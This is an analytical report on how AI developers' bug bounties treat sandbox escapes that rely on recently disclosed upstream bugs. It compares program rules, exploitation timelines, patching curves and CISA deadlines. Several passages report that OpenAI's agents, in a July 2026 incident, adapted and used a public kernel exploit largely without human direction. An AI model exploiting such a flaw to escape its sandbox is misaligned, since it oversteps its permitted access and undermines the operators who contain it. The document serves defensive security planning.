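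SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, among the products covered. The maximum reward, $7,500, is for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations for fixing them. OpenAI may also pay case by case for flaws outside its listed categories if they have a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix. An exploit chain that includes OpenAI's own configuration mistake could meet that condition even if OpenAI can't fix the kernel flaw.

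Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the companion Security Bug Bounty pays up to $100,000. OpenAI may move a report from one program to the other, and it directs researchers to the security program when a flaw gives users access beyond their permissions. A sandbox escape fits that description fairly well. The choice of program could change the maximum reward by a factor of more than thirteen, but average payouts are far below the maximum in both. Quinn gives averages of about $591 over three months in the security program and $500 for the first two rewards in the safety program.

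OpenAI's announcement mentions no exclusion for upstream or recently disclosed bugs. SecurityWeek reports that the safety program follows the security program's rules with some additions, so any such exclusion in the security program's rules on Bugcrowd, which hosts both programs, would presumably apply to the safety program too. Reports on the security program's 2023 launch are only a partial guide to its current rules. Fortune (2023) reported that the program covered the channels through which OpenAI shared data with third-party providers. TechTarget reported that it excluded flaws involving dormant open-source projects, which could mean OpenAI's own abandoned projects or other people's.

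Google's AI program offers up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty, for serious flaws in flagship products such as Search and the Gemini app. heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* notes that rewards are lower for other products, including Jules, Google's programming agent. This ranking suits containment poorly because a programming agent, unlike a search page, routinely runs code. SecurityWeek reports that Google excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems from this program. Neither account mentions a rule on upstream or recently disclosed bugs.

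A developer that excludes upstream bugs often assumes that someone upstream will reward people who report them. That is now less certain for Google's open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program because it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions, most of them invalid. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google's Cloud program may still accept some product vulnerability reports. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

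### Programs that pay for known bugs

Google has paid for exploits of known kernel bugs for years. In November 2021 it offered $31,337 for an exploit that used an already patched flaw and $50,337 for one that used an unpatched flaw or a new technique (Vela, 2021, *Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs and k8s escapes*). It later moved its kernel rewards into kernelCTF, with a maximum of $133,337 per submission (Google, 2023).

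Entrants attack machines that Google has set up with particular kernel versions and prove that the attack worked by retrieving a secret string called a flag. The rules accept both zero-days and 1-days. The basic reward is $21,337, and a zero-day earns $20,000 more. Google pays only the first submission for each vulnerability on each target, so entrants who exploit a newly published bug compete for one reward per target.

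Google's kernelCTF pays for exploits of recently disclosed vulnerabilities, but it processes a submission only after the entrant has published the exploit and at least 30 days have passed since the vulnerability was disclosed. Google recommends waiting those 30 days before publishing so that others have time to install the fix. The entrant can still claim a place in line immediately. Under the same arrangement, an AI developer could receive a report on day 2 and pay for it on day 30, whereas GitHub's rule gives a researcher a reason to keep the finding private until it becomes eligible.

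The rules page names Linux 6.1 and 6.6, which are several years old, so Google may have changed some terms since. The program is still paying, however. *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that researchers at Seoul National University received $92,337 for a kernel flaw they submitted themselves. That total equals the published basic reward plus the bonuses for reliability, a reduced attack surface and a zero-day, plus $21,000 for a second target. Google therefore seems to have used its published reward amounts, under which an otherwise identical exploit of a public bug would earn $72,337. The payment isn't direct evidence, though, that Google still rewards exploits of other people's published bugs.

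Google's rules on known bugs vary by contest. Its v8CTF contest, for the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, accepts exploits of known bugs and offers $10,000, according to SecurityWeek. Its kvmCTF contest, for a hypervisor built into Linux, pays up to $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine but nothing for known vulnerabilities, according to Vumetric's *Google now pays $250,000 for KVM zero-day vulnerabilities* (2024).

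Google's kernelCTF is a useful but limited precedent. Google runs it to learn how people exploit the kernel and whether experimental defenses stop them, so a known bug is almost as useful as a new one. An AI developer would also want to learn whether its outer barriers hold after the kernel fails, but would be less interested in repeated proof that a published kernel exploit works. The flag also makes kernelCTF submissions easier to check than an open-ended report about someone's laptop.

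In May 2026, a contestant at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, received $7,000 for chaining two bugs against Red Hat Linux, even though one was previously known, according to Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. The known bug may not have been public, so the case is only an approximate match for a freshly disclosed bug. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) records one failed attempt against Codex, in which the contestant could not get an exploit working in the time allowed.

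Vercel, a cloud hosting company, offered researchers rewards for escapes from its sandbox from 18 August to 1 September 2026. A flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data could earn up to $50,000 from a pool of $1 million (Vercel, 2026). Each report had to concern a single root cause, and staff based the reward on the greatest impact the researcher could demonstrate. For a chain like SharedRoot, someone would still have to decide whether the root cause was the kernel bug or the access that made it dangerous.

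### The rules compared

| Program and date of terms | Upstream code | Recently disclosed bugs | Chains | Maximum reward | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty, 7 May 2026 | No general exclusion | Case by case if patched under 7 days; excluded if widely publicized and unpatched or patched under 30 days | Allowed when needed to show impact | No general maximum in the policy; $100 for fixes coordinated with third parties | Applies to all exclusions |
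| GitHub, undated | Excluded; report to maintainers first | Eligible 30 days after disclosure, with proof of harm | No specific term | Not in the eligibility rules | Exceptions for substantial impact |
| Microsoft online services, December 2025 | Covered if the flaw is critical and affects a service | No term reported at launch | No term reported at launch | Not reported at launch | Not reported at launch |
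| Microsoft open source, 20 October 2026 | Included components covered, with proof of impact | Publicly known flaws typically earn nothing, at any age | One award per report, the highest that applies | $15,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Microsoft may reject any submission |
| OpenAI safety, 25 March 2026 | No term announced | No term announced | No term announced | $7,500 | Decisions and amounts |
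| OpenAI security, reported in 2026 | No term reported | No term reported | No term reported | $100,000 | Reports may move between programs |
| Google AI, launch terms | No term reported | No term reported | No term reported | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Not reported |
| Google kernelCTF, undated | The Linux kernel is the target | Eligible; payment at least 30 days after disclosure | No specific term | $133,337 in 2023 | Rewards for new techniques |

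None of these programs has published a rule for a chain that combines a recent upstream bug with the developer's own mistake. Suppose a researcher reports such a chain 20 days after the kernel project publishes a bug and its fix together, and the developer's mistake was giving the sandbox access to too many files. Anthropic could exclude the kernel bug and still pay for the file-access mistake, or it could reject the whole chain. GitHub would probably make the researcher wait ten more days. Microsoft might pay if the chain critically affected an online service, but its open-source program would typically pay nothing for the kernel bug, however old it was. kernelCTF could reward the kernel exploit by itself if nobody had submitted that bug first, but the file-access mistake would be outside the contest's scope.

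## How soon published bugs are exploited

Anthropic, GitHub and Schiphol wait 7 to 30 days after a bug is patched or disclosed before treating reports that rely on it like any others. A developer loses little by turning such reports away for a few weeks if attackers usually take months to exploit a new bug, but if they start within hours, the developer is refusing to pay when a warning would help it most.

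Published estimates of how soon bugs are exploited differ widely. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates that attackers in 2025 exploited flaws an average of 7 days before a patch came out. VulnCheck, which keeps a list of exploited flaws, found a median delay of 80 days for the first half of 2026. Both figures can be right because the companies measure from different events, count different flaws and use different kinds of average.

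### What the clock measures

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a reference date to the first known attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first. Mandiant counts from the day a patch is released, while VulnCheck counts from the day the flaw's CVE record is published, which is the public entry that gives the flaw its standard number.

The choice of start date can change the time-to-exploit by weeks. If attackers had first used Copy Fail on 30 April 2026, its time-to-exploit would have been 29 days counted from the kernel project's fix and one day from the public disclosure. It would have been negative counted from Ubuntu's corrected kernel, because Ubuntu had released only a stop-gap by then.

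The date of the first attack is also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that victims often don't disclose it, or give only a month or a quarter, so Mandiant considers its figures conservative. The figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

### Mandiant's mean

Mandiant's figure for the mean time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest figure to mean that exploitation routinely starts before a patch exists.

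That may well be true of the attacks Mandiant sees, but a mean can't establish it. If attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is minus 7 days but the median is 10 days.

According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, Mandiant's published mean time to exploit for 2023 was 5 days, but this excluded 15 outliers that would have raised it to 47. The account is second-hand, but it suggests caution about small year-to-year changes, since a few flaws can shift the mean so much.

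The counts behind the 2023 mean are better evidence on early attacks. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that, of 138 exploited flaws, attackers first used 97 (70%) as zero-days and the other 41 as n-days. Growth in the number of zero-days doesn't explain why the mean has fallen since then, because Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). Attackers may be starting earlier on the zero-days they have, or the n-days in the sample may include fewer slow cases.

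Mandiant's sample also leans toward capable attackers. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on the company's investigations of targeted attacks, including long-running espionage. The three flaws Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days in internet-facing business servers. Organizations hit by unskilled attacks on years-old flaws are less likely to hire Mandiant.

### VulnCheck's median

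VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers all 495 flaws that the company added to its list between January and June, regardless of age. Attackers had used 23.43% of them on or before the day they were published, down from 28.93% in 2025. Another 11% had been public for more than four years before the first recorded attack. Old flaws like these raise the median, and Mandiant's method gives them much less weight.

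The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's counts suggest this was mainly because attackers took up fewer old flaws, although VulnCheck itself concludes that attackers are getting faster. Flaws more than a year old fell from 36% of the total to 30%. The first month, which matters most for a grace period, hardly changed. By day 31, attackers had used 39% of the flaws in the 2026 group, compared with 38% in what appears to be the 2025 group.

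A separate count, grouped by publication date, leads to the same conclusion. Within 31 days of publication, attackers had exploited roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, about the same as the 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Meanwhile, the number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months.

### Rapid7's measure

The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. According to its report *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), the median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. The large gap between median and mean suggests that most of these flaws reached the catalog quickly while a few took many months.

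A catalog can list a bug long after it is first exploited. CISA listed the kernel bug from OpenAI's July incident 39 days after the company's agents had used it. CISA's catalog is also much smaller than VulnCheck's list. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

Rapid7 also reports that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month barely changed between those years. Rapid7 considers only severe flaws, so both results could be correct, but they don't show a general increase in how many new bugs are exploited quickly.

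| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Result in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First known attack | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracked | Mean: 63 (2018), −7 (2025, estimated) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of an attack | All flaws newly added to its list, of any age | Median: 120 (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Severe flaws in CISA's catalog | Median: 8.5 (2024), 5.0 (2025); mean: 61.0, 28.5 |

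### What 7 days and 30 days would cover

These averages don't show how many attacks would begin during a grace period, which requires a count of first attacks by day. VulnCheck gives a single count for the first 31 days. The best available figures for shorter periods are Mandiant's for 2023, when attackers exploited 29% of the 41 n-days within a week and 56% within a month, as CPO Magazine reports. The table converts those percentages into numbers of flaws.

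| First known attack | Mandiant, 2023, from the patch | VulnCheck, first half of 2026, from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Before the period starts | 97 of 138 (70%) | 116 of 495 (23%), including publication day |
| Within 7 days | About 12 (9%) | Not reported |
| Within 30 days (31 for VulnCheck), including the first 7 | About 23 (17%) | 75 (15%) |
| Later | About 18 (13%) | 304 (61%) |

The two sources differ on almost everything except the 30-day row, where both show that attacks on roughly one exploited flaw in six began in the month after the source's starting date. In Mandiant's data, a 7-day period would cover about half as many flaws as a 30-day period. In VulnCheck's data, it could cover anywhere from none to all 75. The VulnCheck number would be about 40 if attacks were spread over the month as they were in Mandiant's sample, but that sample covers a different year and uses a different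 starting date.

This calculation leaves out attackers who were already active when the period began, and a patch doesn't stop them. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before its July 2025 patch, and three more did so afterward. Attackers had used 79% of the flaws in Mandiant's data by the end of the first week and 87% by the end of the month. They had used 39% of those in VulnCheck's data after 31 days. By either count, attackers would often be using a bug before a 30-day grace period ended.

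These percentages cover only flaws that attackers eventually exploited, which are a small minority. VulnCheck added 1.4% as many flaws to its list in the first half of 2026 as were published in that time. Many of the exploited flaws were old, so this isn't quite the chance that a new flaw will be attacked. The ratio implies that about 35,000 flaws were published, so the roughly 200 that attackers used within 31 days were about 0.6% of the new ones. For a flaw picked at random, a month's grace period would almost never coincide with a known attack.

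Researchers trying to get an agent out of its sandbox will look for a bug with a working exploit, and will probably have heard of it through the news. Mandiant found that 58% of the 2023 flaws that received media coverage had no known exploitation, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Among flaws with public exploit code, the figure was 72%. Mandiant presents this as evidence that publicity is a poor guide to when attacks will start. But attackers did use 42% of the flaws in the news, a far higher rate than for flaws in general, though some of the coverage was no doubt a response to the attacks.

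Anthropic's 30-day clause excludes only "widely publicized" bugs. If the clause is meant to give Anthropic time before attacks begin, and not just to limit duplicate reports, it applies to the wrong bugs.

These data don't settle other questions about grace periods. VulnCheck's table has no patch dates, so it can't show how many attacks fall between a bug's disclosure and its fix. None of the three companies counts from the day a Linux distribution releases its corrected package, which may be the date that matters most to developers of local agents.

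### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server. Details of the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, had leaked the day before, and security staff around the world expected mass attacks. CrowdSec, whose software filters traffic to its customers' servers, blocked the first attempt it saw to exploit them about three hours before the CVE records appeared, according to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). The fixes came out 26 minutes after the records.

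*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) says that Amazon later traced attempts back to 17 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the fix. Most of this activity was not serious. CrowdSec saw attempts from 1,187 internet addresses in five days, but half of them sent only one request. The known methods needed several requests to the same server, and only 24 addresses sent ten or more. CrowdSec attributed this to the lack of a public exploit that worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation.

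By 26 October, five days after the fix, nobody had reported the mass attacks that people had feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to break into. Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that the flaws lay behind an attack on a European government agency. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CISA confirmed, also on 26 October, that attackers had exploited the flaws, though the extent was unclear.

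News of real victims came two days later. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and reached a network linked to the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) puts the number of machines at 25 and attributes the attack to a suspected China-linked group. The intrusion was serious, but it affected few machines for software that runs most of the web. In early December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

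PHP2Shell's time-to-exploit depends on what counts as an attack. The first attempt came 4 days before the fix, the first success against a decoy at most 5 days after it, and the first success against a real victim at most 7 days after it. Comparisons of time-to-exploit figures therefore need to account for which event each figure uses.

Skilled researchers were also much faster than the public. By 25 October the security firm Trail of Bits had a private, working exploit that its chief executive called "production-grade", SC Media UK reports. A developer running a bounty program would want reports from people with that ability, but under a 30-day rule counted from the fix, it would not have paid them before 20 November for a report that relied on these flaws.

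### Whether AI speeds up exploit writing

The PHP flaws are also some of the best evidence that AI makes exploits easier to write. According to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026), researchers had found the bugs in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif built working exploits with AI's help. The Hacker News describes the exploit in the later intrusion as AI-assisted too. OpenAI's agents had already adapted a public kernel exploit on their own in July.

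In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's analysis of the same data, Garrity (2026) argues that the danger has been overhyped. He identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help and confirmed attacks on 14 (1.3%), close to the 1.4% rate for flaws in general. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with AI, but Garrity traced 126 published flaws to the project, and attackers had used one.

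His comparison has two weaknesses. First, the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws that had been public for years, while many of the AI-discovered flaws had probably been public for only a few months. A fairer comparison might show that attackers use AI-discovered flaws somewhat more often than other new flaws, although 14 cases are too few to tell. Second, the comparison groups flaws by who found them, but a grace period begins once a flaw is public, when what matters is how quickly someone can turn it into a working exploit.

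Garrity's count of early attacks is stronger evidence for his view. If AI had made criminals much faster by June 2026, more than about 200 flaws should have been attacked within a month of publication. Kutscher likewise doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. But both sets of data end before the OpenAI incident and the PHP flaws. Rapid7 does credit AI and automation with speeding up attacks, but doesn't separate their effect from other causes.

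People wrote exploits fairly quickly even before today's models. Unit 42's *State of Exploit Development*, an older study by Palo Alto Networks' research team, examined 11,079 public exploits for catalogued flaws. Of these, 14% were published before the patch, 23% within a week after it and 50% within a month after it. A working exploit for the kernel bug in SharedRoot appeared one day after disclosure.

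This evidence suggests that AI already helps skilled people write exploits faster, but had not noticeably increased early attacks by mid-2026. Faster exploit writing will affect bounty programs sooner than any increase in early attacks will. Researchers with AI tools can test a new kernel bug against an agent within days, so more of their reports will arrive during a grace period.

### What the data leave out

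These figures all describe attacks on software in general, mostly internet-facing systems, rather than escapes from agent sandboxes, which is the largest problem with using them to set a grace period. Of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, 163 were in website content management systems and 68 in network edge devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Only 44 were in operating systems.

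VulnCheck's list includes 28 flaws in AI products, some of which are agents. But the attacks VulnCheck describes in detail came from outsiders who broke into servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and stole credentials. They don't show how long an agent's sandbox stays secure after someone publishes a kernel bug.

Sandbox escapes are especially easy to miss because of how people detect attacks. Five organizations were the first to report half of the flaws on VulnCheck's list, and they mostly watch websites and internet traffic. An agent that uses a kernel bug on a laptop may send nothing across the internet that they would recognize. The kernel attack of 19 July, for instance, became public only through OpenAI's own report.

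It's hard to say how much these gaps distort the timing for agents. They could well make the danger seem further off than it is, because an agent, unlike most outside attackers, can already run code on the machine.

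## How long deployed systems stay unpatched

A published bug helps an attacker only where nobody has installed the fix or blocked the attack another way. The right length for a grace period therefore depends on how fast people patch as well as how fast attackers act. A patch adoption curve shows patching speed by plotting the share of affected systems still unpatched against the days since a starting date.

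*The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives one of the most detailed public curves of how long known flaws stay unpatched. The curve comes from Qualys, whose software scans its customers' machines for such flaws, and draws on about a billion records over four years. Verizon used a condensed version in its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of how intruders get into organizations.

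### Reading the curve

Qualys counts each flaw once per machine, so a flaw on 500 laptops counts as 500 instances. The data cover only flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), and day 0 is the day CISA listed the flaw. Each yearly cycle runs from November to October. The 2025 cycle contains 527.3 million instances, up from 295.8 million the year before.

| Days since KEV listing | Still open, 2024 cycle | Still open, 2025 cycle | Instances open, 2025 cycle |
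|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 86% | 452.4 million |
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | 359.1 million |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 184.3 million |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 108.4 million |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 70.9 million |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 47.3 million |

The curve shows the share of instances still open to attack on each day after listing. It starts below 100% because organizations had already closed some instances by the day of listing. It falls steeply while organizations are patching quickly and flattens when they have almost stopped. In the 2025 cycle, 35% of instances were still open on day 28, compared with 27% a year earlier.

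Qualys calls the flat stretch at the end the long tail. In the 2025 cycle, about 9% of instances were in it, and that share fell by only 0.7 percentage points in the last 84 days. The true share is probably a little larger, because Qualys had less than a year to observe flaws that CISA listed late in the cycle.

Writing for Qualys, Abbasi (2026) argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that patching teams worked as fast as before but had 78% more instances to handle. That may be right, but Qualys sells automated patching, and a mix of flaws that was harder to patch in 2025 could have produced the same curve.

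Qualys also publishes a curve for calendar year 2025, in which 63% of instances are still open after a week, fairly close to the 68% above. But only 12% are open after 90 days, compared with 21% after 91 days in the other curve. Both curves use the same scanning data, so the share still open after three months depends a good deal on which flaws and months Qualys includes. The figures for the first weeks are more reliable.

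### The clock starts at KEV listing

Bounty rules count days from a bug's disclosure or its fix, while Qualys counts from the date CISA lists the bug, which may be much later. OpenAI's agents used a public kernel bug on 19 July 2026, and CISA listed it on 27 August. Qualys' day 28 would be 24 September, at least 67 days after the bug became public.

Organizations had closed only 14% of instances by the end of the day CISA listed the flaw, however long the flaw had been public. So if CISA lists a bug late, the share still open 28 days after disclosure could be far above 35%. Organizations may patch bugs that CISA never lists even more slowly, since a listing is one of the stronger reasons to patch.

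Qualys does measure some flaws from their disclosure, including Follina, a 2022 bug in a Windows support tool. It found that in an average organization, about 79% of affected machines were unpatched after 7 days, 57% after 14 and 42% after 23. Patching was slower in the first week than on the 2025 curve, but about level with it by the third. Follina is only one flaw, and it affected ordinary Windows computers, so it is a weak guide to how people patch Linux kernels.

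### Nine days and 43 days

Qualys reports a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it, the same in both cycles. Verizon's median for fully patching a flaw is 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The two figures appear to measure different things, though both start from detection.

The 9-day median covers only closed instances, so it leaves out the 47.1 million that were still open when Qualys stopped observing. It also counts each machine separately, whereas Verizon's phrase "fully patched" suggests that an organization has finished only when it has fixed every affected machine. If a company updates 60 of its 100 vulnerable laptops within 9 days and the last one on day 43, its median time per laptop is 9 days or less, but it took 43 days to get rid of the flaw.

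The completion rates fit this explanation. Organizations closed 91% of the instances in Qualys' 2025 cycle. But the more than 13,000 organizations that Verizon studied fully remediated only 26% of their KEV-listed flaws, down from 38%, CyberScoop reports. A single unpatched server keeps a flaw from counting as fully remediated. Because most of the flaws were never fully remediated, the 43-day median probably describes only those that were.

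An AI developer deciding on a grace period needs the curve rather than either median, because the curve shows how many users are still exposed on a given day. Organizations had closed half of all instances about 17 days after listing, based on interpolation between the curve's points.

### Why one half-life misleads

It is tempting to reduce the curve to a single rate. If people patch a constant fraction of the remaining systems each day, the share still open after *t* days is

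open share = 0.5^(*t* / *H*)

where *H* is the half-life, the time in which the open share halves. Setting the share to 35% on day 28 gives

*H* = 28 × ln 2 / ln(1 / 0.35) ≈ 18.5 days.

The formula predicts that 77% of instances would be open on day 7. Qualys reported between 60% and 71% in each of the four cycles, and 68% in 2025. The prediction is too high mainly because the formula starts at 100%. If it starts at 86%, as the 2025 curve does, the half-life becomes 21.6 days and the prediction for day 7 falls to 69%, very close to the reported 68%. Organizations therefore patched at a nearly constant rate for the first four weeks.

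After that, the formula greatly underestimates how many instances stay open. With an 18.5-day half-life, about 3% would be open on day 91, but the reported share was 21%. By day 364, about 600 of the 527.3 million instances would remain open, but 47.3 million did. Separate half-lives for each stretch of the 2025 curve show how much patching slowed.

| Days since KEV listing | Half-life over this stretch |
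|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 21 days |
| 7 to 28 | 22 days |
| 28 to 91 | 82 days |
| 91 to 182 | 149 days |
| 182 to 364 | 312 days |

The patching rate falls because the curve mixes systems that people patch at very different speeds, and after the quick ones are patched, most of those left are slow. Qualys examined 52 prominent flaws and found that the median time to close them on users' own computers and programs was consistently under 14 days. The median for one flaw in Cisco's network software was 232 days.

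Most of the improvement in patching comes in the first 28 days. Extending a grace period from 28 to 91 days would give more people time to patch, but it would reduce the unpatched share by only another 14 percentage points and leave researchers unpaid for nine more weeks.

### Hosted and local agents

Only the developer patches a hosted agent, so every user is exposed until the developer installs the fix. The share of unpatched systems then drops from 100% to zero, or falls steeply if the developer updates its servers in batches. There is no long tail of users who ignore updates.

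When a local agent ships with its own virtual machine, all users stay exposed until the developer releases a rebuilt image, and only then can they begin to update. If the developer releases the image on day 10, the share of users still exposed on day 30 is the share who did not update within 20 days of the release. When a local agent relies on the operating system's own sandbox, Apple or the Linux distribution releases the fix instead of the developer.

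Hosted and local agents can be compared using Qualys' concept of exposure-days, the number of vulnerable systems multiplied by the days each stays vulnerable. A hosted agent with 100,000 users and a fix on day 10 accumulates a million exposure-days. A local agent with as many users and a new image on day 10 accumulates the same million, plus one for each day that each user delays the update.

Qualys gives no separate curve for AI agents, so the closest substitute is its median patch time for users' computers, which is under 14 days. But patch times vary widely between programs. For a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, the average organization took 137 days after disclosure to patch, and about 15% of affected systems were still vulnerable after a year. Tenable grouped KEV-listed flaws by product type and found the highest share of unpatched machines among development tools, followed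 by virtualization software, and a coding agent in a virtual machine belongs to both groups.

A developer whose local agent calls a model on the company's servers could plot its own patching curve by counting how many installations of each version connect each day. It would have to record the versions of both the application and the virtual machine image, because an up-to-date application can contain an old kernel.

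### Old browser engines in coding editors

Public reports from 2025 show how long the developer's part of the delay can last. Cursor and Windsurf are code editors with built-in AI agents. Both are modified copies of Microsoft's VS Code, which contains Chromium, the engine behind Google's Chrome browser. A Chromium fix therefore has to pass through several other projects before it reaches Cursor's users.

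OX Security's *The Curse of the Fork* reported that both editors used VS Code 1.99.3 when the current version was 1.103.2. Their Chromium engines were six major versions behind, although VS Code itself had kept its engine up to date. Chromium released a major version about every four weeks at the time, so the editors were more than five months behind.

OX Security then attacked the latest releases of both editors through a Chromium flaw that Google had already patched. Its *Forked and Forgotten* reports at least 94 known flaws in the old engines and 1.8 million affected developers. A post on Cursor's user forum, *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*, gives Cursor's engine version as 132, though the fix was in version 138. The post also quotes a news article saying that Cursor dismissed OX Security's report.

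Windsurf mentioned newer components in its mid-October 2025 release notes, according to KomodoSec (2025). Cursor released version 2.0 on 29 October without stating an engine version, and users' screenshots still showed older builds.

These reports give the versions in use at particular times, so they can't show how quickly users update. An old version number also doesn't prove that each of the 94 flaws was exploitable in the editors, and OX Security demonstrated only one. But the reports show that someone who installed every update immediately could still be exposed for months. When a product's updates don't contain the fix, a high rate of automatic updating is weak evidence of safety.

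The engine displays web content and is not the sandbox that confines the agent, so the case is only an analogy for an old kernel in a virtual machine image. But in both cases, only the developer can ship the newer component.

### CISA's deadlines as a benchmark

The US government sets patching deadlines for its own agencies, though how quickly a developer should patch is partly a matter of judgment. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires civilian federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and lets them postpone minor ones. The previous directive allowed 14 days for most flaws newly added to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, requires cloud providers to follow matching rules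 from the same date.

An agency answers four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine:

- Is the flaw in CISA's KEV catalog?
- Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the software, or reveal everything on the system?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers. The three-day deadline applies when at least three answers are yes. In three of those five combinations, the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in. For the other combinations, the deadline is 14 days, 60 days or the next major upgrade or rebuild.

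For a kernel bug that gives total control, the last answer is always yes, which leaves these deadlines:

| Machine running the kernel | Attack automatable? | Deadline before KEV listing | Deadline after KEV listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not publicly reachable, such as a typical laptop | No | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| Not publicly reachable | Yes | 60 days | 3 days, with investigation |
| Publicly reachable, such as a server open to outside users | No | 14 days | 3 days, with investigation |
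| Publicly reachable | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, with investigation |

A bug that lets an ordinary user take full control of a laptop usually falls in the top row, because an attacker first has to get code onto the machine. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says that every KEV-listed flaw that gives an attacker total control has a three-day deadline, but CERT/CC's table gives 14 days for this kind of bug.

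Agents make it harder to answer CERT/CC's question of whether attackers can reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it. OpenAI's agents did much of this without human direction on 19 July. One such event doesn't show that attackers can do it reliably, but it makes it risky to assume they can't when assessing a machine that runs agents. FedRAMP already tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. For an unlisted kernel bug on a publicly reachable server, that assumption shortens the deadline from 14 days to three.

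CISA gave agencies three days to fix the kernel bug from that incident. That deadline matches the table if CISA assumed either a publicly reachable machine or an automatable attack.

The directive differs from a bounty's grace period. According to Automox, which sells patching software, its clock starts when CISA lists the flaw or the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first, rather than at disclosure. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out that the three-day deadline assumes a patch or mitigation already exists. FedRAMP also lets providers reduce the danger instead of fully fixing the flaw, if they make it unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically.

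The shortest deadline, three days, is meant to be rare. Tenable reports that at one large agency, CISA found only 1% of instances needed action within three days, while more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. Most organizations would struggle to meet the three-day deadline. Interpolation from Qualys' 2025 curve suggests that about 78% of instances were still open three days after listing and 55% after 14 days.

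Even so, the directive is a useful benchmark for hosted agents. If outside users can reach the server, an agency would have at most 14 days to fix such a kernel bug once it had found the bug there and a fix existed. A developer that excludes reports of such bugs for 30 days after a patch allows itself more than twice as long. The directive is less useful for local agents, because an unlisted kernel bug on a laptop may have no fixed deadline.

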